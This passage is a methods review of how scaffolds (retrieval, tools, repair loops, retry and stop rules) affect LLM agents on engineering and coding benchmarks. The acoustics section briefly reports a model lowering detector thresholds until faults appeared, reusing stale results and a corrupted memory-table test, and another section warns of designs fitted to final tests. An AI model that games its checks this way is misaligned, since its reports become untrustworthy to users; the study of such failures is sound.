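| MCP-SIM (12 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Retrieval seems to help when the collection contains something the task requires that the model can't easily get from memory, the prompt or an error message. On FoamBench, the tutorials contain exact settings and missing geometry, and Opus 4.6 gained 15.5 points from them even with a working repair loop. It already solved every problem in MCP-SIM, a set of finite-element problems. SimBench uses PyChrono, a Python library for simulating mechanical systems, and Shi and Zhang attribute most of its difficulty to building the right physical model rather than remembering the syntax. Making tutorials optional made no difference, and requiring the model to read them added three cases, which could be chance because each condition was run only once.

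The FoamBench gain might also be smaller than it looks if the 17 additional cases come from a couple of tutorials. Shi and Zhang's 96.4% isn't comparable with the 88.2% they set beside it for Foam-Agent. The first is the share of cases with accurate results, while the second is the share of cases that ran, using a much older model.

Repair also remained important. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 71.8% of the cases when it could issue only two OpenFOAM commands, enough to build a mesh and run the solver once, and on 96.4% when it could issue up to ten. Some cases need more than two commands even if every file is correct, so repair accounts for only part of the rise.

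Xiao and colleagues got a larger effect from a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.1, by telling it to copy the closest tutorial, change as little as possible and use the log to repair errors. On the nine tutorial variants, the number of cases that ran to the end rose from four to nine, and seven had an error below 10%. The prompt changed several of the model's behaviors at once, so retrieval may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also made the runs cheaper, because the model edited copied files instead of writing new ones.

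GPT-5.2 completed all four of Xiao and colleagues' obstacle flows with both the tutorial-first prompt and the ordinary one. The tutorials seemed to give it a better first mesh in two cases.

Copying a tutorial can also cause errors when it nearly matches the request, because the model may keep settings that should change. For a cylinder placed off-centre in a channel, MiniMax-M2.1 found a closely related tutorial and reused its mesh without moving the cylinder or resizing the channel. Shi and Zhang saw similar failures with newer models, which sometimes kept every setting from a tutorial and missed a boundary condition that the request implied. They therefore prompt the model to compare the request with the tutorial before writing any file, checking the dimensions, mesh resolution, boundary types and time settings, and to state every difference.

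## The control loop, tool interface and recovery rules

Unlike retrieval, a scaffold's control loop, tool interface and recovery rules don't supply engineering knowledge, but they can determine whether a run succeeds. In a simple control loop, the scaffold runs any tool calls in each of the model's replies and returns the results, until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. A model that can solve the engineering problem can still fail if it writes a tool call that the scaffold can't parse, leaves its answer in the wrong place, runs out of attempts or stops too early.

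### Verilog problems with and without tools

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVDP, a benchmark of 783 hardware design and verification problems. For the 617 "non-agentic" problems, a single prompt contains everything the model needs. The other 166 are "agentic" and come as small folders of files for a system that can use tools, but a converter can turn them into single prompts.

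In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) ran the same agentic problems in two ways. Without tools, the model received all the files in one prompt and answered once. With tools, it worked in a loop with Linux commands, a Verilog compiler and a simulator.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.39% | 42.39% | −5.0 |
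| GPT Codex-5.3 | 41.96% | 45.65% | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.74% | 43.48% | +6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.05% | 21.74% | −12.3 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 92 problems, so a five-point difference is four or five problems. The study gives no error margins. Kimi K2.5's loss of about 11 problems is harder to explain by chance.

Yubeaton and colleagues also compare the tool scores with the models' results on non-agentic problems, such as 58.61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two sets contain different problems, which makes tools look much more harmful in this comparison. The non-agentic scores are consistent with a set of 302 code-generation problems that need no commercial simulator, a subset that *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) describes. According to the counts in *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026), 134 of those 302 involve completing or improving existing code, which none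 of the 92 agentic problems do. The 92 include 22 problems about reusing existing modules and 20 rated hard, and the non-agentic set has neither kind. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.66% on the non-agentic problems and 36.74% on the agentic ones, so changing the problems alone lowered its score by 14 points.

Even on the same problems, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. In the tool condition, the model wasn't shown the files and had to find and read them itself. It also had to submit its answer by editing the files, because a text answer didn't count. Yet the baseline instructions, adapted from CVDP, were to finish by writing out a patch. A model that wrote a correct patch but never applied it would presumably have failed.

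Crashes might explain both losses in the table. Under the baseline instructions, 39.1% of Kimi K2.5's runs crashed. If none of those runs passed, about 36% of its remaining runs did, which is close to its score without tools. The same calculation gives about 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which crashed in 9.1% of its runs. This check is rough because crashes may be more common on hard problems, which would inflate the pass rate among the remaining runs.

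In one run, Gemini wrote a pseudo-random number generator, fixed a compile error and simulated the circuit. The scaffold then returned the long simulation output in full, which pushed the context past the model's limit of about a million tokens, and the next model call failed. The crash had little to do with circuit design, and shortening the output would probably have prevented it.

### Stricter instructions and extra tools

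Yubeaton and colleagues next replaced the baseline instructions with five required steps. The model had to read every file, write a plan, make only the planned changes, check them with the available tools and signal completion only after the design compiled. A third version of the scaffold added Verilator, which looks for suspicious code, and Yosys, which translates a design into logic gates and can expose structural faults.

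| Model | Baseline | Five steps | Five steps, extra tools | Crash rate in the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.39% | 47.61% | 47.39% | 9.1%, 1.7%, 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.30% | 20.65% | 22.83% | 35.9%, 31.5%, 39.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.74% | 25.00% | 23.91% | 39.1%, 25.0%, 35.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28.26% | 27.17% | 28.26% | 27.2%, 12.0%, 8.7% |

The new instructions raised three of the four scores by three to five points and brought Gemini 3.1 Pro back to its level without tools. GLM-4.7 crashed less than half as often with them but solved one problem fewer. A run that doesn't crash can still finish with a wrong design. Runs that finished with a wrong design made up 50% to 96% of all failures, depending on the model and the version.

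Adding Verilator and Yosys changed the scores by about two points at most. Yubeaton and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning matters more than the range of tools, which may be right, since neither program checks a circuit against its specification. But a sample run labelled as the five-step version without extra tools already calls both programs, so the last two versions may have differed less than their labels indicate.

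The sample run also shows how an instruction can prevent wasted work. The task was to convert binary numbers to Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by one bit. The model found the specification file, wrote one line of logic and compiled it. Verilator then gave warnings about the supplied testbench. The model's instructions were to ignore warnings in files it had not changed, so it checked its own circuit separately and moved on.

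Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a simulation in 27.2% of its correct baseline runs and 7.8% of its wrong ones. The gap was 23 points with the five-step instructions and 26 with the extra tools. This correlation could arise even if simulation didn't help, because a model can simulate only a design that compiles, and it is more likely to get that far on an easy problem. Some runs also crash before they reach a simulation. A comparison between models shows the opposite pattern. GLM-4.7 simulated in 96.7% of its baseline runs and scored 28.26%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated in 18.0% and scored 42.39%. Measuring the effect would require allowing simulation in some runs and blocking it in others, as Zhang and colleagues did for Simulink.

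### How the model calls its tools

A scaffold can offer the same abilities through different interfaces, such as separate tools to search, read and edit files, or a single tool that runs whatever code the model writes. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared such interfaces while keeping the model and the rest of the scaffold fixed. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, giving each agent its normal tools, a shell without special editing tools, or a single code-execution tool.

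On 100 bug repairs from SWE-bench and 93 computing tasks, with three runs each, the choice of interface changed pass rates by less than three points. It had more effect on cost. Compared with the cheaper of the other two interfaces, the single tool cut Claude's costs by 25% on the computing tasks and Codex's by 20% on the bug repairs. For Claude on bug repairs, it increased output by 40%, because every edit required a script. (Claude's total cost there rose by 14%, which was not statistically significant.)

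The interface seems to have mattered more for older models, presumably because newer ones have learned to use a shell well. Yang and colleagues report that in 2024, SWE-agent's purpose-built commands for searching and editing code raised its success rate on SWE-bench by 10.7 points over a plain shell.

Less familiar tools can still need a translation layer. The system in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) lets the model request an action in ordinary language and then finds the matching function. On ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to many external services, replacing this layer with raw function definitions cut the average pass rate from 75.1% to 16.1%. Removing the component that checks results and triggers a new plan cut the pass rate to 47.6%. Other parts of the scaffold were built to work with the translation layer, so a system designed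 for raw definitions from the start would probably score higher than 16.1%. Losing the MATLAB interface in the SimuVerity experiment had a similarly large effect to removing the translation layer.

### Recovering from failed finite-element runs

Finite-element scripts often fail because the software can't mesh the part or the solution doesn't converge. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) compared three responses to such failures in Mechanical APDL, Ansys's script-driven finite-element program. They ran 50 simple tasks, mostly beams, plates and cylinders, three times each per response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked alongside a smaller local model.

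Without recovery, the first failure ended the run. With fixed rules, the scaffold searched the error log for four known problems and edited the script accordingly. For example, it doubled the element size after a meshing failure. With model-driven repair, the model read the log and rewrote the script. If it tried to stop after a failure, the scaffold made it try again.

| Recovery | Script executions allowed | Completed | Average human score, out of 4 |
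|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 69.3% | 2.74 |
| Fixed rules | 2 | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Model-driven repair | 4 | 92.7% | 3.59 |

Model-driven repair had twice as many executions as the fixed rules, so some of its 15-point advantage may come from the extra attempts. A control that generated up to four scripts from the original prompt would help separate the effect of repair from the effect of extra attempts. But the model might have repeated many of its mistakes in such a control, because Lin and colleagues had switched off random sampling.

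A run counted as complete if it produced at least one image of the results, whether or not they were correct. A fixed rule can help a run meet this criterion while making the analysis worse. For example, doubling the element size may let the solver finish, but a coarser mesh usually gives less accurate stresses.

The human scores are more informative. Two raters judged the images from all 450 runs without knowing which recovery condition each run used. The table shows the first rater's averages. The second rater scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower but ranked the three conditions in the same order. Model-driven repair scored significantly higher than both fixed rules and no recovery, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.17). However, the raters could judge only what the images showed, and a stress plot can look normal even when the beam has the wrong supports.

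Lin and colleagues also report a total score out of 10, which adds points for autonomy and efficient recovery. Model-driven repair scored 9.16, fixed rules 7.03 and no recovery 5.60. The autonomy points exaggerate the gap between model-driven repair and fixed rules, because the fixed rules required a person to confirm each patch and so could never earn full marks. Runs without recovery never earned full marks either, although more than two thirds of them finished on the first execution.

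### Retry limits and restarts

The effect of a retry limit depends on what the scaffold counts. In Shi and Zhang's OpenFOAM experiment, cutting the limit from two commands to one lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 71.8% to 0.9%. Most cases need one command for the mesh and another for the solver, so almost none of that drop comes from losing the chance to repair errors.

A limit on iterations can also change which tasks look difficult. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.3 revise its solutions to nine categories of CVDP problems until they passed the benchmark's own tests. All nine categories reached 100%, but debugging took 13 iterations and code completion took 82, so a limit of 13 would have made code completion look harder than debugging. Yu and colleagues warn that a design repaired against the final tests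 may fit those tests rather than the specification.

Their stop rule also determined where improvement ended. In one category, the model writes inputs for testing a circuit. When the last problem passed, these inputs exercised an average of 97.9% of each design, and the loop stopped there because passing did not require higher coverage.

Some scaffolds limit how long the model can work on an unpromising design. ChipArc, a Verilog system, keeps the best design so far and accepts a change only if the official tests show an improvement. If repair stalls, it starts again from the specification with an empty history. With Kimi K3, ChipArc solved an average of 88.7 of the 92 agentic CVDP problems, and a modified version of another scaffold, ACE-RTL, solved 83.3. ACE-RTL always continues from its latest design, even if the last edit made it worse, but the scaffolds also differ in other ways, so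 this may not explain the whole gap. Neither score is comparable with the results of Yubeaton and colleagues, because Kimi K3 is a newer model and both scaffolds used the official tests for feedback.

Wang and colleagues tested the restart separately on 18 cases in which ChipArc's first series of repairs had failed. Restarting solved 12 of them, while continuing the repairs with the same nominal budget solved five. Restarting solved eight cases that continuing did not. In all eight, the number of rewritten lines was at least 70% of the length of the failed design, which suggests that ChipArc had been refining a poor approach in the first series.

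Predicting which runs to abandon is harder. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested learned predictors of failure on coding systems with a fixed token budget. The predictors gained at most 1.98 percentage points over restarting the same number of runs at random.

### Removing and corrupting parts of an acoustics system

*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026) varied one part of a scaffold at a time. The system looks for nine types of fault, such as dropouts and clipping, in synthetic recordings from inside an electric car. Four of its 13 small programs measure properties of a recording, and the other nine are detectors that each decide whether one type of fault is present. The detectors need numerical thresholds, which the full system reads from a file.

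The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 terra, with ten runs per cell. The first two rows count correct runs. The third averages the accuracy on faulty recordings and the accuracy on clean ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The last two use F1, which is 1 only if the system reports every fault and no false ones.

| Task | No programs | Undocumented programs | Documented programs | Documented, with thresholds |
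|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a clean recording | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 | 10/10 |
| The same, but a colleague is convinced it is faulty | 1/10 | 9/10 | 3/10 | 10/10 |
| Sort 50 recordings into faulty and clean | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Name the fault types in 50 recordings | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Name the types and times in 50 recordings | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The thresholds, which are engineering knowledge, made the clearest difference on most tasks. The documentation, which only explains how to use the programs, mainly changed how the model worked. With documentation but no thresholds, the model ran all nine detectors in 71 of 80 runs. Without documentation, it never ran all nine and often judged the measurements itself. Adding documentation raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others.

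Without the thresholds file, the model made up its own thresholds. If the detectors found no fault, it lowered the thresholds and tried again until they did. This stopping rule probably explains many of the false alarms on clean recordings.

Only two of the 80 runs with the thresholds fell short of a perfect score, and in both the system mishandled its results. In one, it lost them and reported every recording as faulty. In the other, it submitted results left over from an abandoned attempt. In one run that should have had no programs, the model found them still on the disk and used them.

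Hildenbrand and colleagues then put a corrupted table of thresholds, which contradicted the correct table, in the system's memory file. When the instructions mentioned both tables equally, the model used only the correct one in 25 of 30 runs, only the corrupted one in four, and both in one. When the instructions favoured the correct table, the model used it in all 30. Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model work through more steps before acting, led it to consult both tables in 11 of 30 runs, but its scores did not clearly improve. No experiment used instructions that favoured the corrupted table, so it is unclear how far the model would follow bad instructions.

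Replacing GPT 5.6 terra with the weaker GPT 5.6 luna lowered the full system's score on the last task from 1.00 to 0.80 but made no clear difference to sorting recordings into faulty and clean. Hildenbrand and colleagues conclude that a weak model sets a limit that no scaffold can overcome, but two models from one family are limited evidence for such a general claim. On the last task, the weaker model with thresholds scored no worse than the stronger one without them (0.80 against 0.69).

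### Stopping too early and too late

The acoustics study also includes a design problem, in which the system had to shape an array of obstacles that lets air through but reduces sound by a required amount. It could simulate up to 60 candidates. Eight of 12 designs met their targets. The nine runs without a ready-made search program used only three to ten simulations each, and one ended half a decibel short of its target with 53 simulations left.

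In all 12 runs, the model's assessment of whether its design met the target matched the grader's, so it submitted four designs that it had assessed as failing. The task included no instruction to use the full budget. Hildenbrand and colleagues argue that the system needed a rule for when to stop rather than a better model. CAX-Agent's forced retries are such a rule, but they respond to failed simulations rather than missed targets.

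Early stopping is common on other long tasks. The AutoLab benchmark lets systems submit work for grading several times within a budget. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that 65.6% of AutoLab runs ended because the model stopped, after a median of 32% of the budget. Models tended to stop after submitting something, whether or not they were still making progress. The last submission was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for earlier submissions in the same runs.

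Coding models also make the opposite mistake and keep working after they have solved the task. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that, with perfect hindsight, stopping or selecting a patch when the model's own tests passed could have cut the cost of Qwen3.6-27B by 57% in the SWE-agent scaffold but only 25% in mini-SWE-agent, without lowering its success rate. For models that rarely saw their tests pass, the possible saving was 5% at most. Later edits can also destroy a correct fix, according to evidence cited in *Termination Lag* (2026).

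Telling a model its budget doesn't necessarily improve its decisions. In experiments with tools that return useless evidence, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that models with a stated budget tended to work until the deadline. When the budget doubled, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls to the failing source, but succeeded no more often.

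## Is it the feedback or the extra attempts?

A repair loop gives a model both information about a failed attempt and another attempt. Because sampling is random, a second try can succeed even if the model learns nothing from the first. Attributing all of the loop's improvement over a one-shot answer to feedback therefore counts these lucky successes too. For example, *ISA-Bench* (2026) gave models up to five attempts at programming games that use unusual machine languages, with execution results between attempts. On one game, the number of solutions across all models rose from 76 to 154. These totals don't show how much of the rise came from repaired errors and how much from additional sampling.

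The simplest control is blind resampling. The scaffold resends the original prompt, without the failed attempt or any error message, and allows the same number of attempts as the repair loop.

### Why the control has to be an experiment

The effect of retrying should be measured, because it can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. Suppose a system solves 46% of tasks in one attempt. If every task has the same 0.46 chance of success, three independent attempts solve 1 − 0.54³, or 84%, a gain of 38 points. If half the tasks have a success rate of 0.90 and the other half 0.02, the average is still 0.46, but three attempts solve 99.9% of the first half and 5.9% of the second. That is 53% overall, a gain of only 7 points.

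For a given average success rate, retrying helps most when all tasks are equally hard. The simple formula assumes they are, so it tends to overstate what blind attempts would achieve and understate the value of feedback. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, GPT-5.4's rise from 46.0% to 59.8% over three attempts lies between the two results above, so it could mean that feedback helped or that it did harm. *PDEAgent-Bench* has no resampling control to show which, and neither does the *CAX-Agent* comparison.

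### Counting every program

The equal-budget comparison for repair loops goes back to *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), which tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on APPS, a harder set of contest and interview problems. In each run, the model first wrote several independent programs. If none passed the tests, it diagnosed each failure and wrote one or more repairs. Olausson and colleagues counted both first drafts and repairs, and compared the pass rate with pass@k for the same total number of independent programs.

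Variety among the first drafts helped more than repeated repairs of a few. With ten first drafts and one repair of each (20 programs in all), GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many APPS problems as with 20 independent programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each (22 programs in all), it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent programs. Its best result was 8% above the baseline of an equal number of independent programs.

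Counting only programs leaves out the text generated for the diagnoses, so the study also plotted pass rates against the number of tokens generated. The main trends remained, although repair looked somewhat less useful when the system worked on one program at a time.

Weak diagnosis was part of the problem. For 40 failed programs, Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations of the errors with ones written by people, mostly graduate students. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in 7 of 80.

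### A placebo for error messages

An equal-budget comparison can show whether a loop beats resampling, but not which part of the feedback made the difference. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, borrowed the placebo from medicine to find out. The experiment used MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered once, and then had up to eight retries on the problems it had failed, under four conditions:

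- Blind resampling used the original prompt alone.
- The placebo added the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong.
- Real feedback added the failed program, a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- Reflection used the same feedback and told the model to explain the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

The table gives the share of problems solved after eight retries, with the number of output tokens in parentheses.

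| Parameters | One-shot | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% (63k) | 68.8% (90k) | 68.8% (129k) | 68.8% (345k) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% (76k) | 70.9% (89k) | 73.5% (84k) | 74.3% (284k) |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% (49k) | 80.2% (59k) | 81.0% (55k) | 82.8% (122k) |

Blind resampling, which asks the model again without feedback, raised the smallest model's score by 18.3 points over no retry, while feedback raised it by 12.2. The placebo was significantly worse than resampling for the two smaller models. For the largest, no condition differed significantly from resampling.

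The test results themselves added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points to the placebo's score, from the smallest model to the largest. None of these differences was significant, but the experiment could have missed a small benefit, since 2.6 points is about ten problems.

Blind resampling also produced the least output at every model size. The saving of 2.5 to 5.5 times in Verma's abstract is relative to reflection. Compared with ordinary feedback, resampling halved the smallest model's output but reduced that of the other two by only about 10%.

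Despite these results, the tests are still needed, because in every condition the scaffold ran each program against them and stopped when one passed. Without feedback, the model just wasn't told how its programs had done on the tests.

### Anchoring on the failed attempt

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, a tendency to edit the previous program lightly instead of trying another approach. Verma scored the textual similarity of consecutive attempts from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the model saw its failed program. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were near-copies, with a similarity above 0.95, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling, so eight such retries try far fewer than eight different approaches.

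Reflection made models anchor somewhat less on the failed program. It also did best among the three conditions that showed that program, except at 1.5 billion parameters, where all three tied. This fits the anchoring explanation, but here similarity to the failed program is only correlated with failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. It found that small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, and that they were much less likely to do so when the call and its error message were replaced with a short note that an attempt had failed.

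Verma tested whether extra code in the prompt distracts a small model by adding two solved examples of other problems, chosen at random or by keyword search. Scores changed by between −2.4 and +1.9 points, with no significant changes. Verma concludes that the harm is specific to the model's own failed program. The comparison is imperfect because the scores without examples equal the one-shot rates. The examples therefore seem to have affected only first attempts, whereas the 6.1-point penalty built up over eight retries. The result also doesn't contradict the gains from OpenFOAM tutorials, since a short Python function rarely depends on undocumented file formats or missing geometry.

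The penalty itself replicated well. The main runs used compressed versions of the models, but feedback lowered the score of an uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model by 6.3 points, almost the same as in the main runs. In DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another laboratory, the placebo lowered scores by 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 6.7 billion.

Across six configurations, the placebo penalty shrank as the one-shot success rate rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that solves more problems on the first attempt has fewer unsolved problems to which the penalty can apply. As a share of the problems that failed at first, the penalty was 14% to 18% in the four weakest configurations, 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for the largest Qwen model. The penalty seems smaller for stronger models, but the trend is less smooth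 than the correlation suggests.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) did find that the content of feedback helped models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The study used 290 model-problem pairs on which all eight earlier samples had failed, and allowed four new attempts per condition.

| What the model saw | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
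| Failed program and generic filler | 11 |
| Failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

True facts offset the harm of showing the failed program, but the combination did no better than leaving both out. The advantage over filler also reversed in a small second sample. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small models, found no reliable benefit from error content.

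### Repair in somewhat larger models

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about repair. The study compared up to five attempts with error messages against five independent answers on each of HumanEval's 164 problems.

| Model | Repair | Resampling | Tokens, repair | Tokens, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195k | 219k |
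| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155k | 255k |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102k | 223k |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112k | 231k |

Resampling beat repair only for the weakest model, which roughly continues the trend in Verma's data. The differences are small, though. Llama 3.3 70B solved only four more problems with repair than with resampling, and the study has no significance tests.

The two methods also differed in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Repair ran at zero, where the model nearly always picks the most likely continuation, and resampling ran at 0.8. Resampling needs some randomness, because at zero it would mostly return the same program. But repair could have run at 0.8 too, as it did in Verma's study. Arimbur acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of error messages from the effect of temperature.

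The token comparison has a more serious problem. Repair stopped at the first success, while resampling always produced five answers. According to the round-by-round results, Llama 3.3 70B made 236 repair attempts, using about 475 tokens each. The 820 resampled answers used about 280 tokens each. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, after a similar number of attempts, it would have used roughly 66,000 tokens, well below repair's 112,000. Repair therefore probably used fewer tokens only because resampling had no stop rule. Verma used the same stop rule in every condition and found that resampling used fewer tokens.

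### Frontier models and physical measurements

A short Python program usually passes or fails its tests, and a failing test may reveal little about the cause. A circuit simulator can report that an amplifier's gain is slightly too low and identify which transistor is in the wrong operating state. That information could make it useful to keep most of the previous design.

*AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of feedback on current models. The task is to move a working analog circuit to another chip-manufacturing process, often with a lower supply voltage. Each model had three tries at 50 feasible tasks. In the feedback condition, the simulator ngspice returned every measured quantity with its limit, as well as each transistor's operating point. An engineer would have the same information, because the task states the limits.

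The first column below shows the average of the published pass rates for single answers. The second applies the simple formula to that average, which assumes that all tasks are equally hard. The last two columns show measured results.

| Model | One answer | Three tries, by formula | Three blind tries | Three tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 19% | 46% | 30% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 53% | 32% | 52% |
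| GPT-6-sol | 13% | 35% | 20% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10% | 27% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 17% | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-6-luna | 9% | 24% | 12% | 12% |

For four of the six models, the formula's estimate is within about a point of the result with feedback, so an experimenter who relied on it would conclude that feedback made almost no difference. Compared with the measured control, however, feedback raised scores by 10 to 20 points for those four models and by 26 for GPT-6.1-sol. Much of the benefit came on the 28 tasks with the hardest specifications, of which GPT-6.1-sol solved 13 with feedback and two without.

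This is good evidence that Verma's result doesn't extend to every model and tool. It doesn't show why, because both the models and the feedback differ from those in the Python experiments. Capability alone can't explain which models benefit, because GPT-6-luna gained nothing, while Claude Haiku 5.5, which did slightly worse on single answers, more than doubled its score. The experiment also had no placebo, so the measurements may not account for the whole gain.

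Another experiment with a strong model comes closer to isolating the effect of what numerical feedback contains. *SimAuthor* (Wang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs that generate realistic medical signals, such as heart sounds, and scored them from 0 to 1 on how closely the signals resembled real recordings. The full system revises earlier programs using a report on how their output differs from the recordings. With 100 attempts per method, it beat independent sampling on all six tasks, and it stayed ahead when sampling got about 380 attempts to match its token use.

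Removing the report but keeping the score and the rest of the loop lowered the final result on every task. For one heart-valve condition, the result fell from 0.557 to 0.152, below the 0.184 from independent sampling. Revision without the report also did worse than sampling on a second task. Even a strong model can therefore do worse by revising than by starting again when the feedback is poor. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025), which had models design machines in a physics simulator, also found that selected details of the simulation generally helped more than a score alone.

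Measurements don't always add much, however. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make existing software faster without changing its behaviour. It succeeded on four of 25 tasks in the first round. After two more rounds with the measured speed-up as feedback, it succeeded on ten, compared with eight with blind retries and seven with more detailed timing reports that accounted for measurement noise. The abstract credits timing feedback with the entire rise from 16% to 40%, but the speed figures added only two tasks over blind retries, few enough to be chance.

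In the benchmark's main runs, the models could also time the code themselves, and did so 58% of the time. If GPT-6 Astra could do the same here, its "blind" retries were much better informed than those in Verma's study. The comparison would then measure only what the official figures added to the model's own measurements.

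## How to divide a score between model and scaffold

When a team replaces its model and its scaffold at the same time, the scores before and after can't show which change was responsible. To find out, the team also has to run the old model in the new scaffold or the new model in the old one. These two tests can produce very different estimates of how much each change contributed.

### Removing one part or adding one part

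An ablation removes one component from a complete system, while the reverse experiment adds one component to a bare system. The two can give different estimates of a component's effect, because that effect can depend on which other components are present.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning instructions, tool use, memory, structured reasoning, and reflection (a prompt that asks the model to assess its last step). Liu scored answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, by word overlap with the correct answer. Adding reflection to a system with only tool use lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score over ten runs from 0.233 to 0.193. Removing reflection from the system with all five components barely changed the average, from 0.177 to 0.181. With the 70B version, adding reflection to tool use raised the score from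 0.369 to 0.441, but Liu ran that comparison only once.

An ablation can underestimate a component's effect if another component can do the same job, as with retrieval and repair in OpenFOAM, or overestimate it if removing the component disrupts the workflow, as in the Simulink experiment.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Regenerate, Debug*, removed parts of a scaffold that repairs kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation on an accelerator chip, such as a matrix multiplication. The full system repaired 18 of 27 kernels that ran but returned wrong numbers. It repaired 13 without its knowledge base of past fixes and 15 without its diagnostics. Removing the diagnostics also switched off the knowledge-base search that relied on them, so the system repaired more kernels after the larger removal, but the difference between 13 and 15 may well be chance. Without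 its adaptive stopping rules, the system again repaired 18, including four that the full system had failed to repair.

An ablation is also uninformative if the test tasks never trigger the component. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a small scaffold in which they can switch off context management, planning or the direct listing of tools while keeping the rest of the loop fixed. They point out that some components operate only under particular conditions. For example, the scaffold summarises old messages only when the context fills up, so switching off summarisation would have no effect on short tasks.

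### Crossing models with scaffolds

A crossed design runs each model in each scaffold on the same tasks. Sun and colleagues used this design with two models and two scaffolds, their own Debug-Agent and the repair mode of Huawei's CANNBot. The table shows how many of the 27 kernels each combination repaired.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| CANNBot | 12 | 16 |
| Debug-Agent | 18 | 21 |

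The main effect of the scaffold is the average gain from changing it, taken over both models. The main effect of the model is defined in the same way. The interaction is the difference between the scaffold's gain with one model and its gain with the other:

scaffold effect = ½ [(18 − 12) + (21 − 16)] = 5.5 kernels, or 20.4 points

model effect = ½ [(16 − 12) + (21 − 18)] = 3.5 kernels, or 13.0 points

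interaction = (21 − 16) − (18 − 12) = −1 kernel, or −3.7 points

The interaction is only one kernel, so the effects of the model and the scaffold nearly add up, and it makes sense here to speak of a single scaffold effect. The evidence that this effect is real is weaker. With Qwen, Debug-Agent repaired eight kernels that CANNBot did not, and CANNBot repaired two that Debug-Agent did not. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

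For larger grids, Wang and colleagues define a model's effect as its average score across scaffolds minus the average of all scores. The interaction for one pair is then whatever the two main effects leave unexplained:

pair's score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the share of runs that end normally with a gradable result. It compares whole scaffolds, each with its own prompts, context management and recovery rules, so identifying which part causes a difference still requires an ablation.

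*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) shows that in a balanced two-by-two design, adding the interaction to the analysis doesn't change the main-effect estimates or their variances. The interaction, as defined above, is harder to measure because its standard error is twice that of a main effect.

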